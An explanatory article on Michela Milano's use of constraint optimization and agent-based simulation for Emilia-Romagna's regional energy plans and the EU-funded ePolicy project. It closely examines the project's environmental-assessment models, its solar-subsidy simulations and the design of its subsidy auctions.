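# Michela Milano's work on AI for policy-making and the ePolicy project

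## Michela Milano, regional planning and the ePolicy project

Michela Milano is an Italian computer scientist at the University of Bologna who works on optimization, which means finding the best of the options that satisfy a set of conditions. Around 2010 she began to apply it to public policy. She did much of that work in ePolicy, a research project she coordinated from October 2011 to December 2014, funded mostly by the European Union. The project aimed to build a decision support system for regional government, which is software that computes and compares options for the person making the decision. Its test case was the energy plan of Emilia-Romagna, the northern Italian region whose capital is Bologna.

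Milano specializes in constraint programming. The programmer states the conditions an answer must meet, instead of writing out the steps to find it, and a general-purpose program called a solver looks for values that meet those conditions. Milano earned her doctorate at Bologna in 1998 and became a full professor there in 2016. She is a former editor-in-chief of the field's journal, *Constraints*.

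Milano has also held several posts related to policy. Her University of Bologna staff page for the academic year 2024–25, *Michela Milano*, lists her as head of Alma AI, the university's research institute for human-centered artificial intelligence. In October 2024 the board of Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research foundation in Trento, chose her to direct its Center for Digital Society (FBK, 2024). FBK's profile of her, also titled *Michela Milano*, lists both posts as current, and its newest item dates from May 2025. According to the same profile, she belonged to the expert group that the Italian government appointed to develop a national AI strategy in 2019 and 2022, and she sits in the Italian delegation to a program committee of Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. Her government advisory work concerns policy about AI, whereas in ePolicy she used AI to help make policy on another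 subject.

### What a regional energy plan settles

A 2004 regional law in Emilia-Romagna provides for a general energy plan that normally lasts ten years. The region's Legislative Assembly approves three-year plans to carry it out, and the regional executive adds a program for each year. The preamble to the second three-year plan, Regione Emilia-Romagna's *Secondo piano triennale di attuazione del Piano Energetico Regionale 2011-2013* (2011), describes this arrangement. The Assembly had approved the general plan and the first three-year plan, for 2008–2010, in November 2007. Milano and her colleagues worked on the second three-year plan.

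For each energy source, planners specify how much power the region should install, how much energy that source should produce in a year and what it will cost. They must account for heating and transport as well as electricity. In 2011 the benchmark was the EU's "20-20-20" initiative, which called for Europe to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20%, get 20% of its energy from renewable sources and improve energy efficiency by 20%, all by 2020.

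A regional plan leaves many decisions open. It may call for a certain number of megawatts from biomass without naming any sites, because provinces and municipalities make the more detailed plans later (Gavanelli, Bragaglia and colleagues, *Multi-Criteria Optimal Planning for Energy Policies in CLP*, 2014). Regione Emilia-Romagna's environmental report on its 2011–2013 plan, *Rapporto ambientale preliminare del Piano energetico di attuazione 2011-2013 dell'Emilia-Romagna* (2011), also states that the plan does not give precise locations for plants.

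The region does not build the plants itself. Citizens and firms install them, so the costs in the plan fall on everyone in the region who invests, and only partly on taxpayers. *Constraint and Optimization techniques for supporting Policy Making*, a 2013 book chapter by Gavanelli, Riguzzi and colleagues, gives the example of biomass. At the time, biomass was profitable enough in Italy that investors proposed plants without any subsidy. Because these plants emit pollutants and residents tend to organize against them, the region capped the number of licenses. A government that wants more solar panels, however, may have to pay people to install them. A plan that is affordable and clean on paper can therefore still fail because too few people act on it.

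### Four steps and three faults

In the 2013 conference paper *Sustainable Energy Policies*, Milano divides policy-making into four steps. In planning, officials set objectives and a budget and take account of physical limits, such as how windy the region is. In environmental assessment, experts estimate how the plan would affect the environment and, to some extent, the economy and society. She uses "implementation" to mean choosing policy instruments, which are the means of getting people and firms to carry out the plan. These include guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, investment grants, tax exemptions, cheap loans and legal obligations. In some Scandinavian towns, for example, the owner of a new home is legally required to connect it to the local heating network. The last step is monitoring, in which officials check whether the instruments, once in force, have achieved what the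 planners intended.

Milano finds three faults in the way governments carry out these steps. Assessment comes after planning, so experts who discover serious harm can only propose corrections to a finished plan. Officials choose instruments without a strategy or any forecast of how society will respond, and they learn the effects only at the monitoring stage. People also do all of this with little or no help from software.

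Assessing plans by hand compounds the problem of assessing them late. Gavanelli and colleagues note in the 2013 chapter that EU rules call for comparing two or more plans, but that European authorities rarely do so because assessment by hand takes so long. When authorities do consider two options, the second is usually to have no plan at all. Milano cites no survey of governments for any of the three faults, and she describes in detail only the practice in Emilia-Romagna. Any wider claim rests on her experience and that of her co-authors, one of whom, Paolo Cagnoli, worked at ARPA, the regional environment agency responsible for the assessments.

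### Strategic environmental assessment and the coaxial matrices

European Union law requires public authorities to assess the environmental effects of certain plans before carrying them out. In Emilia-Romagna, this strategic environmental assessment covers eleven types of plan, including energy plans. Because a regional plan does not name sites, assessors cannot measure the effects of a particular power station on its surroundings and have to judge the effects of each type of power station in general terms.

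ARPA's experts recorded such judgments in two tables, the coaxial matrices, which develop a method that Jens Sorensen and Mitchell Moss published in California in 1973. The first table links activities to pressures. An activity is something a plan provides for, such as power plants or pipelines, and a pressure is a harmful or beneficial effect of that activity on the environment. The second table links pressures to receptors, the features of the environment or society that the pressures change. For example, the activity "coal-fueled power plant" produces the pressure "emission of pollutants in the atmosphere", which affects the receptor "air quality". The same emission also affects human wellbeing, so a single activity usually affects many receptors. Each cell gives the strength of a link as high, medium, low or null.

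In *Logic-Based Decision Support for Strategic Environmental Assessment* (Gavanelli, Riguzzi and colleagues, 2010), the tables covered 93 activities, 48 pressures (29 negative and 19 positive) and 23 receptors. That makes more than 5,500 separate judgments. By 2014 there were 115 activities, while the numbers of pressures and receptors stayed the same. Some of the new activities were closures of old plants, because the region expected to shut fossil-fuel power stations and the original tables dealt only with construction.

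An assessor would open the tables in a spreadsheet and delete by hand every activity that did not belong to the type of plan in question, then the pressures that no remaining activity caused, and then the receptors that no remaining pressure affected. Environmental experts then read what was left and decided which parts mattered most, looking mainly for clusters of "high" grades. Gavanelli and colleagues object in the 2014 paper that this was slow and that experts could miss combinations of "medium" and "low" grades that were important when taken together. Every plan also assigns each activity a magnitude, the planned amount of that activity, measured for example in megawatts for power plants or kilometers for pipelines. Reading the grades by eye is a poor way to account for these amounts, such as when one activity involves 600 megawatts and another involves 10.

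The first computer run on real data, in 2010, exposed a different weakness. The researchers gave their program the tables and an actual energy plan. The plan was meant to increase the supply of electricity, but the program returned a fall in the receptor "energy availability". The team traced this result to a mistake in the tables and corrected it. Gavanelli and colleagues present the episode as evidence that software makes assessments more reliable, and in this instance it did. But the team noticed the mistake because the result was absurd. A wrong grade that produced a plausible result would be much harder to spot, and every later result of the system depends on the same expert-made tables.

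### Planning and assessment in one model

Milano and her colleagues proposed making the assessment part of drawing up the plan, instead of assessing the plan only once it was finished. To do this, they described planning as a constraint problem.

The decision variables are the quantities the planner has to choose, in this case the magnitudes of the activities, such as the megawatts of wind generators and solar panels. A constraint is a condition that the choices must satisfy together. For example, the total cost must stay within the budget, the plants must produce enough energy, and wind power cannot exceed what the region's wind and land allow. An objective is a quantity the planner wants to maximize or minimize, such as cost. Many plans may satisfy all the constraints, and the solver uses the objective to choose among them.

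The coaxial matrices fit into this scheme once numbers replace the grades. Pressures and receptors can then be calculated from the magnitudes, so a planner can set a ceiling on greenhouse gas emissions as a constraint, for example, or maximize air quality as an objective. The solver returns only plans that respect the emissions ceiling, so nobody has to repair them afterwards. A planner who dislikes the result can change a limit and run the program again to get an alternative plan with its own assessment. This addresses the first fault and, for these two steps, the third. It doesn't help with the choice of instruments, because the model doesn't include the citizens and firms who might refuse to build what the plan provides for.

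### From the first prototype to ePolicy

The work with ARPA began before ePolicy did. The 2010 paper, submitted that February, was mainly about assessing a plan that officials had already made, although the team also tried small changes to it. The team then extended the program to generate plans. According to the 2013 chapter, they tested the assessment part on an earlier plan and used it while the region was preparing the 2011–2013 plan. They wrote this version in constraint logic programming, a kind of constraint programming. It had no graphical interface, and only specialists in constraint logic programming could operate it.

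According to the official record, ARPA and the region's energy office completed the environmental report for that plan on 8 April 2011, and the regional executive sent its proposal to the Assembly on 11 April. The authority responsible for the assessment gave a favorable opinion on 7 July, and the Legislative Assembly approved the plan on 26 July. Regione Emilia-Romagna published it in the official bulletin on 12 August. ePolicy started on 1 October, more than two months after the vote.

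The 2011–2013 plan was therefore not a product of ePolicy; in 2011, the region had the earlier prototype. The 2013 chapter can give the opposite impression because it describes the work on the plan, acknowledges ePolicy's support, and refers to the regional council's choice among the alternatives as still to come, although the Assembly had voted two years earlier.

The dates also bear on Milano's first complaint. The environmental report evaluates a draft of 28 March, so the plan still came before the assessment, as usual. But the text could still change, and an Assembly committee amended it in June. The report also has a chapter that uses models to help compare alternative plans, a comparison that Milano's group found missing in ordinary practice.

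ePolicy, short for "Engineering the Policy Making Life-Cycle", was to take the idea beyond this point. It cost €3,272,373, of which the EU contributed €2,559,162, or about 78%. The University of Bologna gives its end date as 30 September 2014, after 36 months, while a copy of the EU's project data, *ePolicy*, has 31 December 2014; the later date probably reflects a three-month extension. Nine partners from five countries took part:

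- **Italy:** the University of Bologna, the University of Ferrara, the region itself and Aster, a consortium that links the region with research institutes and business associations
- **United Kingdom:** the University of Surrey and the consultancy Power Planning Associates
- **Ireland:** University College Cork
- **Portugal:** the research institute INESC Porto
- **Germany:** the Fraunhofer research organization

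The region was thus both a member of the project and its intended customer. *Green Light for E-Policy*, a launch notice on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, promised politicians an easy-to-use system for creating alternative plans and choosing among them.

The design centered on the optimizer, a program that computes plans together with their environmental effects. The other components dealt with people, whom the optimizer leaves out. A social simulator would estimate how the population reacts to the region's policies, and an incentive-design component would use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to find the best way to distribute subsidies. Opinion mining, which automatically extracts opinions from texts such as blogs and social networks, would gauge whether the public accepted a policy. A visualization component would present the results to officials and citizens. Of Milano's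 four steps, the optimizer covers planning and assessment, and the simulator and incentive design cover implementation. Her 2013 paper does not address the fourth step, monitoring, because it can begin only when a policy is in force.

By 2014 the optimizer had become a web application that officials could use without knowing how to program, and Gavanelli and colleagues expected the region to use it for its next plans. In July 2014, in the project's last months, a regional law extended the 2011–2013 energy plan until the Assembly approved a new one, as Regione Emilia-Romagna recorded in its bulletin in 2017.

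## Computing an energy plan and its environmental effects

The 2011 prototype and the later ePolicy application use the same linear model, in which every cost, output and effect grows in proportion to the magnitudes of the activities. If a planner doubles the wind power, its cost, energy output and effect on the landscape also double in the model. This proportionality makes the model very fast to solve, but it is also the source of most objections to the model.

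### The constraints on a plan

Each activity $i$ has an unknown magnitude $a_i$, and the solver has to find values for all of them. In their 2013 chapter, Gavanelli and colleagues separate primary activities, which in an energy plan are the power plants, from the secondary activities that support them, such as power lines and roads. Planners choose only the primary magnitudes. The secondary ones follow from

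$$a_j = \sum_{i \in P} d_{ij}\,a_i$$

where $P$ is the set of power plant types and $d_{ij}$ is the amount of supporting activity $j$ that one unit of plant type $i$ needs, for example kilometers of power line per megawatt of wind.

The plan must also stay within a budget $B$ and supply a required amount of energy $E$:

$$\sum_i c_i a_i \le B \qquad\qquad \sum_i o_i a_i \ge E$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost of one unit of activity $i$ and $o_i$ is the energy it yields in a year. Each energy source then has a range of its own:

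$$F_i\,T \;\le\; o_i a_i \;\le\; U_i$$

The ceiling $U_i$ reflects how much wind, water or land the region has. $T$ is the total energy from all sources, and the minimum share $F_i$ keeps the plan from relying on a single source whose price or supply may fluctuate. Finally, the renewable sources $R$ together must supply at least an amount $L$:

$$\sum_{i \in R} o_i a_i \ge L$$

The 2011–2013 plan considered only renewable sources, so Gavanelli, Milano and colleagues did not need the renewable minimum, according to their manual for the ePolicy version, *Prototype of the global level policy reasoning system V2* (2014).

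### From activities to receptors

An environmental expert suggested the numbers that stand in for the grades in the coaxial matrices: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.75 for high, with 0 for no link. Two weighted sums then give the pressures $p_j$ and the receptors $r_k$:

$$p_j = \sum_i m_{ij}\,a_i \qquad\qquad r_k = \sum_j n_{jk}\,p_j$$

The numbers $m_{ij}$ come from the table that links activities to pressures, and $n_{jk}$ from the table that links pressures to receptors. Harmful links have a minus sign in the second table.

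Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region needs 60 kTOE (thousand tonnes of oil equivalent) of new energy a year and has €390 million to spend. A megawatt of wind costs €2 million and yields 0.1 kTOE a year, and the region has room for 120 megawatts of wind. A megawatt of biomass costs €3 million and yields 0.6 kTOE a year. Biomass has a high link (0.75) to the pressure "emission of pollutants", which has a medium harmful link (−0.5) to air quality, so each megawatt scores 0.75 × (−0.5) = −0.375 on air quality. Wind has a medium link (0.5) to "reduction of air pollution", which has a medium beneficial link (0.5) to air quality, so each megawatt scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The example leaves out power lines and other supporting works.

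Biomass alone would meet the energy target with 100 megawatts, at a cost of €300 million and an air quality score of −37.5. To maximize air quality, the solver allocates the remaining €90 million to replacing some of the biomass with wind. The resulting plan has 60 megawatts of wind and 90 of biomass, costs exactly €390 million, yields exactly 60 kTOE and scores −18.75.

Along with the plan, the solver returns a dual value for each constraint, which is how much the objective would change if the constraint were loosened by one unit. In the example, replacing one megawatt of biomass with six of wind costs an extra €9 million and adds 1.875 points, so the dual value of the budget is about 0.21 points per million euros. The dual value of the wind ceiling is zero, because the plan uses only half the room available. Gavanelli and colleagues suggested in 2010 that planners could use dual values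 to work out how much power they would lose if the law lowered the limit on carbon dioxide, or how far nitrogen oxides would fall if they had one more euro. These answers hold only for small changes. Once the budget in the example reaches €480 million, wind is at its ceiling and a larger budget adds no points.

The weak point in this arithmetic is the conversion of grades into numbers. Low, medium and high give an order, but the sums also depend on the distances between them. With the expert's values, two medium links in a row (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) outweigh a high link followed by a low one (0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19). If medium were 0.4, the two medium links would give 0.16 and weigh less than the other pair. Neither the 2010 paper nor the two 2014 papers report a run with different values.

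Units cause a similar problem. In a sample plan in Gavanelli and colleagues' manual, 1,319 kilometers of overhead power lines enter the sums as 1,319, and 20 megawatts of wind power enter as 20. The lines then take 577 points off the stability of slopes, and the wind generators take off about 6. If the lines had been entered in hundreds of kilometers with the same grades, they would also have taken off about 6. Experts had been reading these grades by eye, so they didn't have to decide how a "high" effect per kilometer compares with a "high" effect per megawatt. The 2010 paper mentions a standardized unit for each activity but doesn't define one.

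### Tests on an earlier plan

After the team corrected the error in the tables that made an energy plan appear to reduce the energy supply, the 2010 program forecast steep drops in air quality and water availability. Both came mainly from new thermoelectric plants, which burn fuel and need cooling water. The evaluator found these results convincing, and Gavanelli and colleagues then looked for better plans.

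The team first let every magnitude move by up to 1% from the original plan and looked for the best air quality. The air quality score improved by 20.3%, while the receptors for energy and for productive resources got worse. The team took this as a sign that small variations can bring significant improvements, but the arithmetic suggests another reading. In a linear model, changing an activity by 1% changes its contribution by 1%, so the total can move by 20% only if large positive and negative contributions almost cancel out. For example, if one activity contributes +95 and another −105, the net score is −10. Raising the first activity by 1% and reducing the second by 1% gives −8, a 20% improvement. In the real plan, the absolute values of the contributions must have added up to at least 20 times the size of the net score. The large percentage is therefore due more to the original score being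 close to zero than to a large change in air quality, and the team did not compare any of the scores with measured pollution.

Next the researchers varied only the types of power plant, kept the energy output the same and again asked for the best air quality. The program switched to wind, which improved the score by 57%. Then they asked for as much electricity as possible without making any receptor worse than in the original plan, and the program could not add any. Both results can hold because the 23 receptors range from riverbeds to cultural heritage, and wind turbines spoil the view. A region can get the 57% improvement only if it accepts some harm to its landscape. Each run took a fraction of a second, so the researchers could discuss results and try variations with the agency's experts on the spot.

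### Adding effects or combining probabilities

Some effects cannot simply be added, because if one road has destroyed a habitat, a second road through the same place cannot destroy it again. The 2010 paper therefore also presents a probabilistic model, which treats the same 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 as probabilities that an activity causes a pressure, or that a pressure affects a receptor. For example, moving dangerous materials outside a site has a 0.75 chance of dispersing them, and so does moving them inside it. Adding the two gives 1.5, while the probabilistic model gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.9375, and further activities can only bring this figure closer to 1.

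The model then sets the chance that each receptor is in good condition to 0.9 if only beneficial effects were found, 0.1 if only harmful ones were, and 0.5 if both or neither were.

This approach handles saturation, but it doesn't account for the size of each activity. An activity either happens or doesn't, so 10 megawatts of a power source count the same as 600. It was also slow, taking 93 seconds to answer one query with just three activities.

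Gavanelli and colleagues compared the two models on all 2,139 pairs of one activity and one receptor. The models always agreed on whether the effect was good or bad, which is not very surprising because both used the same tables. The researchers then showed an expert the pairs on which the models differed most. The expert preferred the linear result for some pairs, could not choose for others, and never preferred the probabilistic result. In one case, both models were wrong. The researchers concluded that effects can often be summed. But the comparison took activities one at a time, so it tested only how several pressures from a single activity combine. It did not test the case where saturation would matter most, when many activities, or a very large amount of one, harm the same receptor.

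The team also tested four models based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true (Gavanelli, Riguzzi and colleagues, *An Application of Fuzzy Logic to Strategic Environmental Assessment*, 2011). Their expert particularly liked the ones that returned a spread of possible values instead of a single number, but the team kept the linear model. According to the 2013 chapter, the fuzzy version was more expressive but harder to use for planning, and an expert chose the linear results over the probabilistic ones as the closest to a human assessment. That comparison is a reasonable test of whether assessors will accept the software, but a weaker test of accuracy, since the team wanted to improve on human assessments.

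### The experts' plan and a computed alternative

For 2011–2013, the region's technicians drew up a plan to supply about 177 kTOE a year of new renewable electricity. In their 2013 chapter, Gavanelli and colleagues compare it with the program's plan, which has the same energy output and air-quality score. The technicians' plan costs €3,014 million and the program's plan costs €2,823 million, which is €191 million (about 6%) less. The last two columns below are calculated from the published tables.

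| Source | Experts' plan: MW added (€ million) | Computed plan: MW added (€ million) | € million per added MW | € million per kTOE a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 10 (84) | 3 (25) | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Photovoltaic | 620 (2,170) | 552 (1,933) | 3.5 | 33.9 |
| Thermodynamic solar | 10 (45) | 5 (22.5) | 4.5 | 45.0 |
| Wind | 60 (120) | 120 (240) | 2.0 | 15.5 |
| Biomass | 170 (595) | 172 (603) | 3.5 | 5.8 |
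| Total | 870 (3,014) | 852 (2,823) | | |

Biomass is by far the cheapest source per unit of energy, but it pollutes. If biomass supplied all the new electricity, the plan would cost €1,031 million and score −897 on air quality. With photovoltaic panels alone, it would cost €6,013 million and score +747. A power plant can score above zero because the model assumes that the region would otherwise import the electricity from neighboring regions, which generate some of it in polluting plants. Per kTOE, wind improves the air-quality score about as much as solar at less than half the cost, so the program moves money from solar to wind.

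The computed plan dominates the experts' plan, meaning it is at least as good on every objective considered and better on at least one. It lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of plans that no other plan dominates. Another plan on the frontier costs the same as the experts' plan and improves the air-quality score from −212.6 to −149.6.

The published frontier also shows how much depends on wind. It starts at the cheapest plan, which costs €2,257 million and scores −483.5. Spending another €125 million raises the score by 125 points. At the table's prices, replacing some biomass with 100 megawatts of wind would cost exactly that much. After that, each point costs about €3 million, which is the price of gaining it by replacing biomass with photovoltaic panels. The program adds no wind beyond 120 added megawatts, so it must have reached the ceiling, which is exactly twice the experts' figure.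 According to the manual, the default limits typically run from half the experts' figure to twice it.

By the same arithmetic, limiting the program to the experts' 60 megawatts of wind and making up the difference mostly with solar would have reduced the saving from €191 million to about €40 million. Most of the saving therefore depends on whether the region could have installed twice as much wind power in three years as its technicians had planned.

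The comparison also covers only cost and air quality. Gavanelli and colleagues note that the windiest places in Emilia-Romagna are its hills, where residents object to turbines, and that migrating birds follow the same winds. They claim the saving only for "a perfect world" in which people carry out the plan as written.

### The 2014 extensions

The region's technicians asked for a version that could also plan the closure of old power plants, which the program represents with negative magnitudes. The team first kept the same equations, but the expert rejected the results because the equations implied that closing a power station would restore the land to its state before construction. The corrected version counts only the positive part of each magnitude, $\max(a_i, 0)$, toward costs and pressures, and the tables include a separate activity for closures, "Reduced use of fossil fueled power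 plants". The manual sets the cost of closing a plant at zero, so plans that include closures look cheaper than they would be.

The new version also calculates emissions in physical units. If plants of one type have an output power $b$, run for $h$ hours a year and turn a share $\eta$ of the energy in their fuel into electricity, then

$$\text{emissions} = f \times \frac{b\,h}{\eta}$$

where $f$ is the amount of pollutant released per unit of energy in the fuel. Two Italian databases supply $f$ for pollutants that include nitrogen oxides, heavy metals and fine dust. For pollution from burning fuel, this replaces the verbal grades with quantities that someone can check against measurements.

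The program's inputs are still rough. It assumes 39% efficiency and 8,000 hours a year for every type of plant, but the energy figures in the 2011–2013 plan imply about 7,000 hours for biomass. If 7,000 is right, the program overstates emissions from biomass by about 14%.

Few policymakers can weigh a kilogram of nitrogen oxides against a kilogram of cadmium, so the team added three indicators based on tables from the European Commission. The indicators express a plan's emissions as equivalent amounts of lead for human toxicity, carbon dioxide for global warming and sulfur dioxide for acidification. The tables often list individual substances, while the emissions data cover only the chemical family as a whole, so the program reports best, average and worst cases and uses the worst when it optimizes.

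The toxicity factors need checking. Gavanelli and colleagues (2014) interpret them to mean that nitrogen dioxide is 300 times as toxic as lead, and the extended version of that paper puts naphthalene at 500 times and benzo[a]pyrene at 0.05 times. This is hard to believe, since benzo[a]pyrene is an established human carcinogen and naphthalene is used in mothballs. The numbers would make more sense as safe exposure limits relative to that of lead, where a higher number means a less harmful substance. If so, the team read the scale backwards, and a plan that minimizes the toxicity indicator could be more toxic than the alternatives.

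The pollution people breathe depends on where the plants are as well as how much they emit, so even correct emissions figures would not measure it. Arpae's *rinnovabili e fotovoltaico in emilia romagna*, an article from the regional environment agency, describes a 2011 map of the areas that exceeded the limits for fine dust and nitrogen dioxide, and argues that rules on siting biomass plants must take air pollution into account. A regional plan does not specify sites, so the program gives the same total wherever the plants are built. The effects on landscape, wildlife and water are still assessed using the verbal grades, and the new version does not deal with saturation.

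The last extension changes how the system handles several objectives. The prototype combined cost and air quality into one weighted sum, but costs ran to billions of euros and air quality scores to hundreds of points, so equal weights produced the cheapest plan. The 2014 version puts the objectives on a common scale and computes an evenly spread set of plans along the Pareto frontier, for as many objectives as the user selects. According to the extended paper by Gavanelli and colleagues, computing five to ten plans takes a few seconds.

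Adding objectives makes it harder for one plan to dominate another, so the frontier rules out fewer plans and leaves more of the choice to the planner. To help, the software draws each plan as a polygon on a chart with one axis per objective, and the paper suggests that a bigger polygon generally means a better plan. But with four or more objectives, a polygon's area depends on which axes are next to each other, so reordering the axes can change which plan looks best.

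## Predicting how citizens respond: simulation, incentives and opinion mining

The technicians' plan for 2011–2013 relied on 620 megawatts of new photovoltaic panels, more than two thirds of its added capacity. The optimizer cannot predict whether households and firms would buy them.

Subsidies are the obvious way to persuade people, but it is hard to tell how well they work. In *Simulation of Incentive Mechanisms for Renewable Energy Policies*, Borghesi, Milano and colleagues (2013) considered the effectiveness of the various incentives unclear. They saw only some evidence in past data that a guaranteed price for renewable electricity, kept stable for a long time, achieves more at lower cost. Comparing subsidies with installations over time cannot settle the question. Installations can peak while support is falling, because cheaper panels can give buyers the same return with a lower subsidy,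 and people may rush to install before an announced cut. The comparison also leaves out the most important figure, how much people would have installed without any subsidy.

Other researchers have found that the money did matter. In *Are renewable energy subsidies effective?*, Nicolini, Porcheri and Tavoni found that the support five large European countries gave renewable electricity between 2000 and 2010 raised both production and installed capacity. *Merging Observed and Self-Reported Behaviour in Agent-Based Simulation* (2019), a paper from Milano's own department, attributes the pace of Italian solar installation in 2006–2011 mainly to national incentives. A regional planner needs to know how much a particular incentive would add. The ePolicy researchers approached this question with agent-based models, which simulate many individual decision-makers who follow rules and influence one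 another.

### How a simulated household decides

Borghesi and colleagues built a model in which the agents are the region and house owners. The region has a yearly budget for aid. Each owner has a roof of a certain size, a sum of money, a yearly electricity consumption that tends to grow, and a share of that consumption to cover with solar power.

The program first does the calculation an installer would do for a customer. From electricity prices, the cost of panels, the subsidies on offer and the interest on treasury bills, it works out how large a system the owner needs and what it costs. It then compares the system with the owner's roof and money:

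| | System fits the roof | System is too big for the roof |
|---|---|---|
| Owner can afford it | Installs, and may choose a larger system | May install a smaller system |
| Owner cannot afford it | May seek a loan | Does not install |

Each "may" in the table depends on a probability the researchers call obstinacy, which represents the owner's inclination toward the green economy. An owner with an obstinacy of 0.3 who is short of money will consider a loan 30% of the time. Obstinacy rises with the number of nearby owners who already have panels, so solar power can spread through a neighborhood by imitation.

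This one number represents every motive other than money, and the researchers set it more or less at random. It also controls a family's willingness to borrow, settle for a smaller system or pay for a larger one. The model therefore cannot represent a family that cares a great deal about the environment but refuses to go into debt.

### Four kinds of regional aid

Borghesi and colleagues used the model to compare four kinds of aid that the region could add to the national feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for solar electricity. They simulated each kind separately, 300 times for every budget from zero to €40 million in steps of €1 million, for a total of about 48,000 runs. They then averaged the installed power for each budget.

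| Regional aid | What the region pays for | Effect of a larger budget in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Interest fund | Interest on the owner's bank loan | Installed power jumps until about €3 million, then stays flat |
| Guarantee fund | Loans that owners fail to repay | Rises almost in a straight line to about €15 million, flat from about €20 million |
| Soft loans | A cheap loan, which the owner repays | Rises throughout, but gradually more slowly |
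| Investment grant | Part of the price of the panels | Rises almost in a straight line to about €30 million, then more slowly |

The interest fund produced the most solar power at almost every budget. The investment grant produced the least, and it was the only one of the four that Emilia-Romagna had used.

This ranking arises largely because paying the interest on a loan costs far less than paying for part of the panels, so the same budget reaches more households. But an interest fund helps only people who are willing to borrow, and in the model that willingness comes from the randomly assigned obstinacy. If real families are more reluctant to take out loans, the interest fund would lose more of its effect than the grant would. Ranking by available budget also puts soft loans at a disadvantage, because the region eventually gets most of the money it lends back.

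The researchers then fitted a curve to the results for each kind of aid. The curve for soft loans explained 98% of the variation among the simulator's own averages, but this figure does not measure how well the simulator matches Emilia-Romagna. The team was still checking the model against national records of solar installations when the paper came out. The computer could handle only thousands of agents, whereas the region had about 1.8 million families, and the researchers did not yet know whether they could simply scale up the results.

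### The Surrey simulator and the household survey

The ePolicy system incorporated a different simulator, from the University of Surrey. It also covers only household solar panels, but it takes more account of what people know and believe. Balke and Gilbert (2013), in *The first complete version of the agent-based model*, describe households that differ in location, housing, finances and knowledge of solar power and its subsidies. A household starts looking for information once enough of its neighbors have panels. *Merging Observed and Self-Reported Behaviour* describes a version in which beliefs, awareness and attitudes determine the chance that a household meets an installation company. After that meeting, the household weighs costs and benefits like an investor.

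The user can switch four policy instruments on or off, which regional politicians helped choose. The region controls two of them, investment grants and help with loan interest, and the national government controls the other two, feed-in tariffs and tax deductions. The program returns the cost of each instrument, the number of households with panels and the energy the panels produce. A map marks the areas that have reached the user's target. Officials were to have access to the controls but not the code, partly so that nobody could alter the simulation to get the result they wanted.

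The project put a questionnaire on solar installations online in March 2013 to find out how real households decide. The ePolicy Consortium's *Periodic report on user community involvement and dissemination V3* (2014) states that the answers were used to train the simulator, but leaves the number of respondents blank. Tina Balke, Peter Johnson and Nigel Gilbert of the Surrey group submitted a paper on household adoption and awareness of subsidies to *Energy Policy* in January 2014. An online questionnaire about solar panels probably attracts people who already have them or are thinking of buying them, so it is much better suited to learning why those people act than why everyone else does nothing.

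Near the end of the project, Kotthoff, Malitskaia and colleagues (2014) ran its largest set of simulations, reported in *Second demonstration of the testbed*. They simulated 3,584 scenarios five times each, covering every combination of the four instruments, with regional budgets from €1 million to €1 billion and four ways of spreading the money over time, for the whole region and for Bologna alone. National incentives raised installed capacity by up to ten times, while regional ones made little difference, and a larger regional budget added no capacity without national support. Feed-in tariffs produced the most capacity, and tax deductions produced slightly less at a much lower cost.

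If that is right, the choice among regional instruments matters much less than decisions made in Rome. Kotthoff and colleagues count the similar patterns for Bologna and the whole region as further validation. But both sets of results come from the same rules, so any mistake in the rules would affect both. Kotthoff and colleagues also say they did not intend the results as predictions or recommendations. Balke and Gilbert had already warned against using the model to claim, for example, that a given subsidy would lead to 20% adoption.

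### Checking later models against real installations

After ePolicy, the Bologna group turned to models it could test. In *Agent based simulation of incentive mechanisms on photovoltaic adoption* (2015), Iachini, Borghesi and Milano replaced the single obstinacy number with many social parameters and had a program adjust them until the model fitted past data. In the thesis behind that work, Iachini took the buildings from the region's own maps and made each household's choice depend on its social contacts, its finances, the environmental benefit and how long the panels take to pay for themselves.

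A model with many adjustable parameters can reproduce past data and still predict the future poorly. *Merging Observed and Self-Reported Behaviour* addresses this problem by splitting 11 years of data from Emilia-Romagna. It takes the model's motives and obstacles from surveys, sets their strength using the first seven years of installations, and tests the model on the remaining years. The paper reports that the model predicted the adoption rate "with great accuracy". It also criticizes an earlier Italian model by Palmer and colleagues, which used all its data from 2006–2011 for tuning and left none for testing.

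This is much better evidence than the ePolicy simulators had, but it covers one region and about four test years, and it shows only that the model can follow installations under the incentives Italy offered. A planner choosing between a grant and an interest fund needs to know how people would respond to incentives that nobody has tried. A model can get the overall trend right and still predict those responses wrongly, for example if it attributes to neighbors' influence some of the growth that came from falling prices.

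### Paying people who would have installed anyway

Emilia-Romagna distributed some of its subsidies through periodic auctions. Applicants stated how much support they wanted, officials ranked the bids by criteria that included the share of the cost the applicant would pay, and the region funded bids from the top of the list until the money ran out. Milano objects that the auctions encourage people to seek subsidies for panels they would have bought anyway.

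Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region has €6,000 to subsidize identical solar power systems. Anna would install one with no help. Bruno needs at least €1,000, Carla €2,000 and Dario €3,000. If they all asked for exactly what they need, the region could satisfy all four, and three of the systems would exist only because of the subsidy.

But the auction pays winners what they ask for, so everyone has a reason to guess the highest request that would still win. Say Anna asks for €2,500, Bruno for €2,800, Carla for €2,100 and Dario for €3,000. The region funds the two lowest requests, Carla's and Anna's, and the €1,400 left over is too little for Bruno's. Anna would have installed her panels anyway, so the region has spent €4,600 to add one system.

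In mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with designing such rules, economists look for a "truthful" auction, in which nobody gains by misstating what they need. One such auction splits the budget equally among as many of the lowest bidders as possible, as long as none of them asked for more than an equal share. (If the lowest losing request is smaller than the equal share, the winners get that amount instead.) Four shares of €1,500 would be too small for Carla and Dario. Three shares of €2,000 are enough for Anna, Bruno and Carla, so each of them gets €2,000. Asking for more would not have raised anyone's payment and could have lost them the grant. The region spends €6,000 and adds two systems.

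Anna still receives €2,000 that she does not need. If the region turned away everyone who admitted to needing nothing, she would claim to need €1,000. A truthful auction, though it removes the guessing, cannot by itself remove the waste that Milano complains about. For that, the region would need information that applicants cannot easily fake, such as how quickly the panels would pay for themselves on a particular roof.

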